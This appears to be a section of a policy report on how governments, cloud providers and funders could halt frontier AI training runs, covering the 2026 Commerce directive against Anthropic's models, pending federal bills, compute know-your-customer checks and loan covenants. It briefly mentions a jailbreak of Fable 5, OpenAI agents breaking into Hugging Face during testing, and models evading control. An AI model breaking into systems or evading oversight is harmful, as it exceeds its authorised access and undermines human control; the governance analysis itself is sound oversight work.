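On 12 June, ten days after signing the order, the administration used a more forceful power. The Commerce Department directed Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public a few days earlier as a version of the more powerful Mythos 5 with safeguards against misuse. The directive covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company had 90 minutes to comply, according to Mondaq. It could not reliably tell which users were American citizens, so it disabled both models for everyone.

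The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic said the technique was to ask Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It said the demonstration had found only minor, previously known weaknesses, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. The company called the directive a misunderstanding and warned that applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all frontier model releases.

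The directive's legal basis was export control. American rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign national as an export, even within the United States, so the directive could cover Anthropic's staff. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security can also send a single company an "is informed" letter, which tells it that it needs a licence for a particular product. The bureau sent one to Nvidia in 2025 about chips for China, and Mondaq sees the directive as consistent with the bureau's growing use of these letters. The government had previously aimed such controls mostly at chips and computing hardware, and the law firm Greenberg Traurig describes the directive as the first known use of its kind.

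Anthropic cooperated with the government and did not go to court. On 26 June, the government allowed it to give Mythos 5 to a limited group of vetted users. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring customers' access to Fable 5 on 1 July, as *Fable’s Return and Fallout* reports. Sources differ on the shutdown's length because the controls lasted 18 days, from 12 to 30 June, while customers were without Fable 5 for 19. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, has sued the government over its lost access.

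The directive was a veto over access, not training. Anthropic kept the weights and its chips, its other models remained available, and its account of the directive mentions no requirement to stop a training run. It could have spent those 18 days training a successor to Fable 5. The directive would not have addressed concerns about what a model might do during training, because cutting off customers does not affect a model running on the developer's own cluster.

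Export control might still disrupt training through the workforce. A similar directive covering a model under development would bar foreign researchers from working on it, and a company with many of them might have to suspend the project. American staff could still continue the training on the same chips. To be certain of stopping it, an official would have to order Americans not to train the model in America, and export law probably would not support such an order.

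The administration had also blocked access without a formal order. In the spring, Anthropic wanted to give more companies access to an earlier Mythos model through Project Glasswing, which let selected organisations use it to find and repair security flaws. The White House refused, and Anthropic complied. The blogger thezvi, in *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, doubts that the White House had a legal right to decide this, but thinks Anthropic would have been unwise to challenge the refusal.

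### Federal bills after the November elections

Anthropic said in June that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Several proposals in Congress would create such a process, and one explicitly covers development.

Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act on 4 June. It would have required safety plans and outside audits every six months, and barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The draft would have had to pass through as many as eight House committees, so it was split into separate bills. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026)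 reported that eleven bills containing most of the draft cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September.

A separate bill, the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), contains the rules for the largest models. Section 8 would let the secretary of commerce suspend a frontier developer's "development, deployment, or internal use" of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a weapon, a crime or cyberattack that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. The bill would not require advance licensing, so training would remain legal until the secretary ordered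 its suspension.

Suppose the example developer received a provisional order on day 40 of its run. The secretary can issue such an order on a preliminary judgement and, if the danger is urgent enough, without warning. The developer would have ten days to request a hearing. The secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request and would bear the burden of showing that adequate evidence supported the order. The provisional order would lapse by day 85. To keep the run suspended, the secretary would need to issue a final order with written findings. That order could last another 90 days, until day 175, and each renewal would require a new finding based on the current facts. The developer could lose 135 days before the first renewal, which would cost about $650 million if the chips stood idle.

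The bill is less clear about when the power begins. It defines "deploy" but not "development", and it defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10²⁶ operations. A company counts as a frontier developer once it has started training such a model. But on day 10 the example model has used only about a third of that number, so the developer could argue that the secretary has no frontier model to suspend yet. A court might reject that argument, since the company plainly intends to cross the threshold. A legislature that wanted a veto before training began would do better to include the planned training compute in the definition.

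Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. The bill would require companies to keep the ability to shut down powerful systems and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown. It would cover systems that cost over $100 million to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) notes that the bill covers only systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents during structured testing. The break-in at Hugging Face began in such a test, with a model OpenAI had not released, so the new power might not have applied.

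The next table compares what these laws and bills could stop and the most that a company could pay for disobeying them.

| Law or bill | Could it halt a training run? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (in force) | No, but the Commission can restrict or recall the model | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 (in force) | No | $1 million per violation |
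| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | No | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | Yes, through a court | 10% of the cost of the training compute, then 30% |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Yes, by order of the commerce secretary | $10 million a day, and up to ten years in prison for wilful violations |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Only if the system is already on offer to customers | $20 million a day for defying an emergency order |

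For the example run, a first penalty under SB 1047 would have been about $70 million. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer that ignored an order on day 40 and finished the run would owe up to $1.05 billion, or 1.5 times the cost of the run. A very rich company might still pay that to beat its competitors, but its executives would find the prison sentence harder to treat as a business expense because they would serve it themselves.

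None of these federal bills is law. In November the Democrats won both houses of Congress, with at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. Her outline of 19 November would let states keep stricter laws, and the new version would reportedly add disclosure and audits for AI systems that help to build their successors. She has not published the full text. Lieu, a member of the incoming House leadership, wants Congress to pass his bill before the session ends in early January.

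Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September that would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists to protect the public. Representative Ro Khanna plans a bill that would ban models capable of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems, until federal safeguards are in place. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects pressure for legislation in the new Congress but considers its scope and timing uncertain under divided government. Trump can veto a bill, and Democrats are far short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override him.

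### Emergency production powers and the electricity grid

A president might turn to the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the government direct private industry for national defence, without waiting for Congress. President Biden used it in 2023 to require developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, under Executive Order 14110. Trump revoked that order in January 2025. In February 2026, during a dispute about military uses of Claude, the Pentagon threatened to invoke the Act against Anthropic. De Mooy mentions the Act as a possible way to force companies into the review that Executive Order 14409 leaves voluntary.

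Using the Defense Production Act to stop a training run would be more difficult. The Act allows the president to allocate "materials, services, and facilities" for national defence. In principle, he could reserve so much data-centre capacity for defence work that too little remained for the run, which would be quite a powerful indirect veto. But Congress wrote the Act mainly to boost production, and it limits the president's control of civilian markets to scarce materials that are essential to defence. A court could well object if the government took over a cluster and left it idle. The FRONTIER Act would settle part of this debate by making its own procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk.

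States can intervene earlier, because a data centre needs electricity before it can train anything. A cluster of 100,000 H100s draws well over 100 megawatts, including cooling, and few sites have that much to spare. A state that pauses grid connections can delay a new cluster until the pause ends. Texas paused grid approvals for data centres in August 2026. In November, voters elsewhere passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, according to Crowell & Moring.

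Pausing new grid connections is still a crude way to control training, because it has no effect on clusters that already have power and delays a hospital's data centre along with a frontier developer's. The developer can also build in another state or generate its own electricity. Texas has a more precise tool in a 2025 law, SB 6, which requires new users of 75 megawatts or more to be able to cut their consumption in a grid emergency. The equipment could in principle interrupt a training run within minutes. However, the law allows these cuts to prevent blackouts, and grid operators have neither the authority nor the expertise to decide that a model is too dangerous to train.

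### Political abuse and prior restraint

Anyone who can stop a training run can use that power to punish enemies or protect friends. Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, raised this concern in criticising the refusal to expand access to Mythos. He argued that arbitrary and informal decisions can be worse than formal regulation because they favour well-connected companies. thezvi agrees, and adds that such decisions make planning impossible and invite corruption. But he concludes that Washington improvised because it had refused to prepare a proper system. He would support prior approval for the largest models if the procedures were formal and hard to abuse.

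The events of 2026 give the objection some support. Before the June directive, the government had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company tried to limit how officials used its models. Nothing published shows that this dispute influenced the Commerce Department in June, but the letter gave no detailed reasons, so outsiders could not rule it out. The FRONTIER Act would give its emergency power to the commerce secretary personally. Lau and colleagues report that House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings linked to Secretary Howard Lutnick's family influenced his decisions on chip exports. A spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. Whatever the investigation finds, a secretary who could veto training runs would make decisions worth hundreds of millions of dollars to particular companies.

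Published thresholds, deadlines and judicial review are usually proposed as ways to keep such a power within bounds. De Mooy points to older export rules, which stated publicly how strong encryption or how fast a computer had to be before controls applied, while the government's assessment methods stayed secret. A published threshold makes it difficult to invent a rule for one company. It is less useful when perhaps five developers are all above it and an official has to judge whose run is too dangerous. Published criteria for that judgement would help, but no test yet predicts a model's behaviour well enough to remove the official's discretion.

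Deadlines are more effective because they limit the damage from a bad decision. The June directive had no announced end date, so Anthropic could not know how long it would last. Under the FRONTIER Act, a provisional order expires after 45 days, and the secretary cannot issue a second one for much the same activity unless the facts have materially changed. But 45 days is still a long delay for a frontier developer, and a secretary who wanted to help a favoured company could hold up its competitor's run for that long on a preliminary judgement, then let the order lapse.

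Courts could do little to intervene. The bill bars them from reviewing a provisional order until the secretary has issued a final one, unless the developer claims that the law or the secretary's authority under it is unconstitutional. After a final order, the developer can sue in the federal district court in Washington, which must hear the case quickly but may overturn the order only if it is unlawful or arbitrary. Developers have even less protection under export control law, because Congress has exempted it from most of the ordinary law on judicial review of agencies. Companies may also prefer not to sue a government whose goodwill they need, and Anthropic did not sue.

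American courts are deeply suspicious of prior restraints, which are orders that forbid expression before it happens. *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) concerned a state board that had to approve films before cinemas could show them. The Supreme Court held that such a board must bear the burden of proof, decide within a short fixed time and allow a prompt court ruling. People now propose similar safeguards for AI.

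A federal appeals court ruled in 1999 that encryption source code could count as speech and that export licensing of it was an unconstitutional prior restraint, but the court later withdrew the opinion. It is uncertain whether the same reasoning applies to training. A developer could argue that training a model resembles writing software. The government could reply that it is regulating the operation of a very large machine, as it does with power plants and aircraft. If judges agreed with the developer, the 45 days without ordinary court review would probably be the most vulnerable part of the FRONTIER Act.

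All these safeguards protect developers from an unjustified veto, but they do much less to protect the public when an official fails to use a veto that is needed. Under the bill, independent verifiers must tell the secretary within 72 hours if they think a very large developer's model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, but the secretary may decline to act. A licence would at least require someone to sign an approval and give reasons for it.

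## Cloud companies as the point of enforcement

An official who refuses to approve a training run still needs someone to stop it. If the developer rents its chips, the company that owns the data centre can stop the run without the developer's cooperation. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that governments should use compute providers as intermediaries, much as they use banks to detect money laundering and airlines to check passengers' identities. It proposes four roles for providers.

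As a securer, the provider protects the chips, network and stored weights from theft. Heim and colleagues think present defences can deal with opportunistic attackers but not with state-backed hackers. As a record keeper, the provider stores who used which chips and for how long. As a verifier, it compares those records with the customer's claims. For example, a developer might claim to have trained several small models when its chip use suggests one large one. As an enforcer, the provider slows, reduces or cuts off the customer's access to chips.

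By enforcing a rule, cloud providers could turn it into a veto, and they can already close a customer's account. However, according to Heim and colleagues, they cannot yet block a particular model without looking at the customer's code or data. This is a problem when a developer trains its next model and serves the public from the same cloud, because closing the account would stop both. To stop only the training, the provider would have to withdraw the cluster used for it. The provider could probably identify a cluster of 100,000 linked chips from the order alone, but smaller training runs would be harder to separate from the customer's other work.

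### One customer from contract to suspension

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes identity checks modelled on those that banks carry out. The example developer's planned run of 5×10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 rented H100s would exceed a compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, and so might trigger these checks.

Before the lease begins, the cloud provider collects the developer's registration documents and the names of its directors and beneficial owners. A beneficial owner is anyone who controls the company or holds at least 25% of it. The provider checks these names against government registers and sanctions lists, and asks what the compute is for and whether anyone else will use it. It reports to the government any customer that fits an official high-risk profile. Possible warning signs include unclear funding and a request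 for far more compute than today's leading models need.

Once training starts, the provider counts chip-hours. At 40% utilisation, 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours, and the cluster uses 2.4 million a day. Egan and Heim want the checks finished before a customer reaches the threshold, but do not say when they should start. If a warning came at 80% of the threshold, or 56 million chip-hours, it would come on day 24, less than six days before the run crossed the threshold.

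However, the provider may not know the utilisation. If it assumes that the chips always run at top speed, the warning comes after about nine days. This is safer, but it would also flag customers whose chips are idle most of the time. For a run this large, the provider does not need to wait for either warning, because an order for 100,000 chips over 145 days already shows that the customer could cross the threshold.

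The provider then reports to the Commerce Department, which decides whether the run may continue. If the decision took 30 days, the run would have used about 1.8×10²⁶ FLOP by then. To avoid this, Heim and colleagues suggest that the provider withhold compute above the threshold until the developer proves that it has notified the government or obtained approval.

If the answer is no, the provider revokes the developer's access and takes the chips out of service, which it could do within minutes. It should also freeze the saved copies of the weights, because otherwise the developer could move the latest copy to another cloud and resume training.

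A developer could also avoid the warning by changing providers halfway through training. If it did 7×10²⁵ FLOP of training with each of two providers, neither would see 80% of the threshold, but the total would be 1.4×10²⁶ FLOP. When American law made banks report cash transactions above $10,000, bank customers similarly split large sums into smaller ones. Congress made this practice, called structuring, a crime.

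Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to measure the rate of computing as well as the total. The example cluster can perform 10²⁰ operations per second at top speed, so a provider would notice it on the first day, however soon the developer planned to leave. Providers could also compare customer lists, though Egan and Heim warn that antitrust law may restrict what competitors can tell one another. It would be simpler for each provider to report to the government, which could add up the figures.

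The banking precedent also shows that such duties achieve little without penalties. American regulators did not enforce the reporting rules between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. Reports rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985. Compliance cost American financial institutions an estimated $40.7 billion in 2022. Egan and Heim expect a much lighter burden for compute because only a few providers and customers operate at the scale of frontier training.

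### American rules on reporting and remote access

Executive Order 14110, which President Trump later revoked, would have put part of this scheme into practice. It required the Commerce Department to make American cloud providers identify foreign customers and report any who trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The department proposed rules in January 2024. Even then, as Heim and colleagues pointed out, no explicit authority required a provider to stop a foreign customer from training a model that someone might later misuse.

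The United States has since regulated the cloud for a different purpose. Chinese companies could not buy the most advanced American chips, but they could apparently rent them in Malaysia, Singapore and other nearby countries (National Law Review, *BIS Buys a New Toaster*, 2026). A Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule on remote access to chips took effect on 19 November 2026. According to the bureau's announcement, the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions (BIS, 2026).

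The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a foreign data centre that gives certain companies computing capacity above a set limit. These are companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China or Russia. The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, the bureau's measure of a chip's computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) repeats a TechCrunch estimate that this equals about 750 H100s. At 40% utilisation, 750 H100s would take more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ FLOP, so the rule applies to customers far below the frontier.

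The rule also applies to chips after their sale. A data-centre operator that starts serving a covered company above the limit needs a licence, even though no chip has moved and the operator may have had no part in importing them. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that operators already providing such access have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The bureau will decide applications case by case, according to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026).

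Chip sellers have to ask for evidence that a data centre checks who owns its customers. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes a data centre's failure or refusal to provide enough information as a red flag that the seller must resolve before the sale. Under the stricter reading in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the seller is presumed to know of a violation. Either way, a data centre cannot protect the seller by withholding information. The same principle would be useful against a developer that refused to explain a large training run.

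The rule's legal basis is less secure. The bureau had previously advised that providing computing capacity was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the user. It supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would give it power over remote access. The House passed the bill 369 to 22 in January (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026), but the Senate had not passed it by mid-November. WilmerHale therefore questions whether the bureau has the authority for everything in the rule. The bureau maintains that selling compute to Chinese companies in this way has been illegal since 2023, a position that astonished the lawyers at National Law Review.

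Suppliers were already adding conditions of their own. Nvidia has indicated that it will not sell to customers who rent more than half of their GPUs to Chinese companies, according to a CNBC report cited in Mint's *Nvidia flags legal risks for chip buyers*. A provider that depends on Nvidia would have a strong reason to comply.

None of this restricts an American developer. The remote-access rule does not limit how many chips OpenAI or Anthropic can rent, or require their cloud providers to report a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. It does show that a government can require cloud companies to identify customers and turn some away, even in data centres abroad. Applying the same requirements to training in the United States would need a new law.

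### When a provider may suspend a customer

Without such a law, a provider has to rely on its contract. Amazon Web Services' standard customer agreement lets Amazon suspend a customer immediately with notice if the customer breaches the agreement, poses a security risk to others or could expose Amazon to liability. Amazon can also end the agreement immediately to comply with a government request, or for any reason with 30 days' notice. Google Cloud's standard terms usually give a customer 24 hours to correct a breach of the acceptable-use policy, but allow immediate suspension if needed to comply with the law or protect the service.

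These powers are broad enough to cover the incidents of July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, because a provider could reasonably call that a security risk to others. A provider would find it much harder to suspend a customer on the grounds that the customer's next model might become too capable, since neither set of terms treats that as a violation. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers add conditions on AI development to their terms and enforce them without waiting for legislation.

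Standard terms are only a guide, because the largest customers negotiate their own contracts and keep most details private. A developer that spends $0.7 billion on one training run would presumably ask for longer notice and a chance to correct any breach.

Large customers also commit to years of purchases. In October 2025, OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Many contracts for AI computing are take-or-pay, meaning that the customer pays for reserved capacity even if it doesn't use it. These contracts can help a provider that wants to suspend a developer. Under Amazon's standard terms, a suspended customer still owes its fees, so the provider would lose little at first and the developer could not easily afford to move to another provider.

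But a provider that suspends a run takes a serious risk, because it would be in breach if a court later found the suspension unjustified. Renting out the example cluster for five years would bring in about $8.8 billion, and few executives would endanger that revenue over a disputed forecast of what a model might do. Some providers also depend heavily on one customer. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, received 62% of its 2024 revenue from Microsoft. A law could reduce this risk by protecting providers that suspend a run in good faith and settling who pays the $4.8 million a day while the chips stand idle.

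Cloud providers have cut off customers on policy grounds before. On 9 January 2021, three days after the attack on the US Capitol, Amazon told the social network Parler that it would suspend Parler's account the next day. Amazon said Parler had failed to remove posts that encouraged violence. Parler sued, arguing that the contract gave it 30 days to fix a breach. A federal judge found that Parler was unlikely to win on that point and refused to order Amazon to restore the service. The site was offline for about five weeks before it returned with another host.

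Microsoft took a narrower step in September 2025, when it disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. The Guardian had reported that the unit used Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls collected through mass surveillance. Microsoft said it had confirmed parts of the report from its own business records, without reading the customer's data. This supports the idea that a provider can investigate a customer while respecting its privacy. However, Microsoft acted only after journalists published the story, and The Guardian reported that the unit had already moved its data elsewhere.

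Both companies could act quickly and without a court order, but neither case involved a training run. Parler was also a small customer that Amazon could afford to lose. A frontier developer would have more trouble than Parler finding a new host, since few providers have 100,000 spare chips in one place, but any provider that did would want the business.

### When the provider is not independent

The provider is a useful enforcer only if it will act against the developer. Google trains its Gemini models in its own data centres, and Meta and xAI run their own large clusters. At these companies, the staff who could switch off the chips answer to the same chief executive as the staff who want to train the model. The provider therefore fails the last of the four questions about outside control, because the developer can overrule it.

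OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their compute, often from companies that own part of them. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI in October 2025, and Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic, partly to win it as a cloud customer. If Amazon stopped an Anthropic training run, it could lose rental income and reduce the value of its stake in Anthropic. Google also competes with Anthropic, so it might be tempted to interrupt a rival's training, and even a justified suspension would look suspicious.

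Congress could reduce these conflicts by writing providers' duties into law. Heim and colleagues want any such rules to cover companies that use their own data centres, so that Google could not avoid them by saying it has no customer. Egan and Heim are more tentative and leave in-house computing for further research. A statutory duty would probably work best on the cloud companies that supply OpenAI and Anthropic. Microsoft would be foolish to risk penalties against its whole cloud business to hide one customer's training run. Google, Meta and xAI would in effect be reporting on themselves, although the threat of prosecution might give their compliance staff more influence.

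A regulator could also send a stop order directly to the cloud provider. The provider, which has a financial interest in the run, would no longer have to make the decision, and it would have a defence if the developer sued. Microsoft or Amazon could then cut off OpenAI or Anthropic without the developer's cooperation. An order to Google, Meta or xAI would go to the developer itself, with no second company to carry it out. If the developer defied the order, officials would have to ask a court to enforce it or find some way to cut the electricity.

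Combined reports from all providers would mainly help with OpenAI and Anthropic, because the government could add up the compute each company rents across Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others. For Meta and xAI, officials could at least compare the clusters the companies declare with Nvidia's sales records. Google trains its models mostly on chips it designs itself, so officials would need records from the chips' manufacturers.

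## Investors, lenders and public funders

A cloud company loses rent if it stops a training run, so it has good reason to keep the chips running while the developer pays. Investors and lenders can intervene earlier by setting conditions on the money that pays the rent. They have the most influence just before they provide that money. Afterwards they have only their contractual rights, which give them little influence if the developer can raise the same sum elsewhere.

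### How funders attach conditions

A funder can commit a total sum but pay it in tranches, releasing each one only when the developer has met stated conditions. Construction lenders, for example, owe each payment only after an engineer certifies that the builders have finished the agreed stage. The lender can withhold money without proving that anyone broke a promise, but it loses this power once it has paid the last tranche.

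Investors who buy shares often ask for a list of reserved matters, which are decisions the company may not take without their consent. The usual ones are issuing new shares, selling the company and borrowing above a certain amount. The list could also include starting a training run above 10²⁶ FLOP. Such a right continues after the investors have paid for their shares and applies no matter who finances the run, so it comes closest to a private veto.

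Lenders rely more on covenants. A borrower may promise to keep a minimum amount of cash, carry insurance or avoid pledging the same assets twice. If it breaks a covenant and does not fix the breach in time, the lender can stop lending, demand early repayment and seize collateral. If the collateral includes the developer's lease on a cluster, the lender may be able to take over the lease and decide who uses the chips.

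A cross-default clause makes a default on one loan count as a default on the borrower's other loans. Borrowers prefer a milder version called cross-acceleration, which applies only after the first lender has demanded repayment.

Supply contracts for compute can contain conditions too. A provider can hand over capacity in stages, or a funder can pay the provider directly so that the developer never handles the cash. But many large supply contracts currently make it harder to stop training, because a developer with a take-or-pay contract saves almost nothing by pausing.

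### A loan that depends on a safety certificate

Suppose a lender finances the example run of 5×10²⁶ FLOP, with rent of about $144 million due in advance every 30 days. In plain words, the loan agreement might contain this clause:

> The lender will make each payment only after the independent supervisor certifies that the run may safely continue until the next payment date. If the supervisor refuses or withdraws a certificate, the company will stop the run within 24 hours. It will not resume the run, on any chips or with anyone's money, until the supervisor issues a new certificate. Breaking this promise is a default. The promise lasts until the run ends, even if the company repays the loan early.

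The clause is written for a developer that cannot dismiss its supervisor. Suppose the supervisor tests a saved copy of the model and refuses a certificate on day 55. The lender then withholds the payment due on day 60. If the clause ended after its first sentence, the developer could pay the rent itself and carry on without breaking any promise. Because the clause also requires the developer to stop, the lender's refusal to pay works something like a veto.

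A developer that ignored this duty would be in default. The lender could demand back the $288 million it had already lent, but a rich developer might gladly repay. Covenants normally end with the loan, so without the clause's last sentence, the developer could end the duty by repaying. The lender would also want an injunction, a court order to keep the promise. A judge will usually grant one only if money would not make up for the breach, so the agreement should explain why money would not be enough.

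The agreement also has to specify who pays for the idle chips, which cost $4.8 million a day. If the developer pays, it will fight the supervisor over every certificate. If the lender pays, it will want the supervisor to approve the run quickly. Splitting the cost would weaken both incentives but not remove them.

A lender that abruptly cuts off funding can also face a lawsuit. In *K.M.C. v. Irving Trust* (1985), a federal appeals court upheld a $7.5 million verdict against a bank that had refused, without warning, to advance money to a grocery business within its agreed credit limit. The bank argued that it had discretion to refuse. A lender whose contract explicitly made funding conditional on a certificate would be much safer, because the decision would not depend on the lender's judgement and the developer would have known the condition from the start.

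### One funder in a $50 billion compute bill

A frontier developer usually has many sources of money. Suppose its compute costs $50 billion a year and one funder supplies $5 billion of that. The funder has a right to withhold its money, but the developer has not promised to stop training if it does. If the funder withheld the money and the developer used a tenth fewer chips for the example run, the run would take 161 days instead of 145. More likely, the run would not slow at all, because it costs $0.7 billion, less than 2% of the yearly compute bill, and the developer could cut something else.

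Now suppose the funder is a lender that uses the certificate clause. Other lenders supply $20 billion of this year's bill and are still owed $30 billion from earlier years, and all their loans have cross-default clauses. The supervisor's refusal doesn't trigger these clauses, since a developer that stops the run has kept its promise. If the developer carries on, it defaults on every loan. Together, the lenders can then withhold $25 billion, half the year's bill, and demand immediate repayment of the earlier $30 billion, which few companies could ignore.

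But cross-default allows the other lenders to stop lending without requiring them to. If the developer is profitable and pays on time, they may well waive the default for a fee. They may also refuse to accept the clause, because a supervisor they did not choose could push their borrower into bankruptcy. The funder with a tenth of the bill can therefore increase its power only if the others agree in advance to stop when it does.

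Anthropic is an example of a developer that could easily replace the $5 billion the funder could withhold. The company published a prospectus for its stock-market listing in October 2026. At the end of June it had $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*. The total is 26 times the amount at stake. Anthropic could also draw on money from customers. thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* gives third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, or $5 billion every 27 days.

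Anthropic's bills are growing too. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* puts its long-term purchase commitments and leases at $900.9 billion, mostly for compute, with about half due through 2030. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026) gives a total of $895.4 billion, from the amended filing of 2 November, plus another $150 billion to $175 billion under arrangements without fixed amounts. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that the five largest deals with stated amounts would cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver the capacity.

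At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic's revenue is about $67 billion a year, $36 billion less than those five deals would cost. Its cash and investments could cover that gap for more than three years if it had no other costs. Funders' influence is therefore modest now but could grow quickly if revenue stopped rising. Lenders would then worry about repayment and might press the company to release models faster.

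Much of this spending is hard to cancel. An earlier confidential draft of the prospectus listed at least $518 billion of spending over a decade, about 80% of it non-cancellable or payable regardless of use, according to a Reuters report relayed by IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reports that Anthropic also agreed to pay SpaceXAI, which makes the rival Grok models, about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceXAI delivers all the promised capacity. The $5 billion in the example would cover about seven weeks of those payments.

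Earmarking money for safety research runs into a similar problem, because a developer can shift its own money elsewhere. Anthropic said that safety work received 6% of its AI research and development compute in a sample week in July. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.9 billion on compute for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. At 6%, safety's share would be about $360 million. If a donor then gave $300 million of computing time for safety, the company could cut its own safety compute by the same amount and use the savings to train larger models. To prevent this, the donor would have to require the company to maintain its previous safety spending, and would need an audited ledger to check that it did.

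### Microsoft's rights over OpenAI's compute

For several years Microsoft had considerable control over where OpenAI trained its models. It became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider when it invested $1 billion in July 2019 (OpenAI, 2019). According to Microsoft (2023), it still was when the companies extended their partnership in January 2023.

In January 2025, Microsoft exchanged its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's new capacity for a right of first refusal. OpenAI could look for another provider, but had to offer Microsoft the chance first. Microsoft (2025) also said that it had "approved OpenAI's ability to build additional capacity", mainly for research and training. This implies that Microsoft had the power to refuse.

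In October 2025, when OpenAI converted its business into a public benefit corporation, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal and OpenAI made a $250 billion cloud commitment. Microsoft (2025) listed both terms in one announcement. Amazon later planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI and supply it with cloud services. Microsoft hinted that it might dispute the deal but took no legal action, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026). In April 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced new terms that allow OpenAI to sell all its products through any cloud.

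Microsoft did well on the four questions about outside control. Because it supplied OpenAI's computing capacity, it could see how many chips OpenAI used. It had authority under the contract and could refuse to supply more capacity, and OpenAI could not cancel these rights alone. But Microsoft traded them away in larger commercial deals. A private investor with a safety veto could also trade it away, unless the contract required the consent of someone with no financial interest.

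Two provisions from October 2025 resemble safety conditions. Under one, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology would extend to models developed after artificial general intelligence (AGI), "with appropriate safety guardrails". AGI roughly means AI that can do most valuable work at least as well as people. This provision concerns how Microsoft uses finished models and does not limit OpenAI's training.

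The other term limited training compute directly. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before OpenAI declared that AGI existed, Microsoft's models would be subject to compute thresholds, which were much larger than the systems used to train the leading models of the time. The two private companies agreed to this limit without a regulator's involvement, but it bound only the investor, and its likely purpose was to stop Microsoft from overtaking OpenAI with OpenAI's own technology. The April 2026 announcement mentions neither term, though both could remain in the unpublished contract.

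### Investments paid in stages

Other investors have offered OpenAI funding in stages. In September 2025, Nvidia announced a plan to invest up to $100 billion, releasing the money as OpenAI installed each gigawatt of Nvidia's systems. The plan was only a letter of intent, and in February 2026 Nvidia instead joined a funding round with $30 billion. AMD, a competing chip-maker, gave OpenAI the right to acquire up to 160 million of its shares, in portions that depend on how many gigawatts of AMD chips OpenAI deploys and on AMD's share price. Amazon planned to invest $15 billion at once and another $35 billion after OpenAI met further conditions.

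In March 2025 SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, agreed to invest up to $40 billion in OpenAI, but could reduce this to $20 billion if OpenAI had not changed its corporate structure by the end of the year. OpenAI completed the change in October, but it had its own reasons to restructure, so SoftBank's condition may not have been decisive. Still, the deal shows that a frontier developer will accept a large payment that depends on something other than sales or technical progress.

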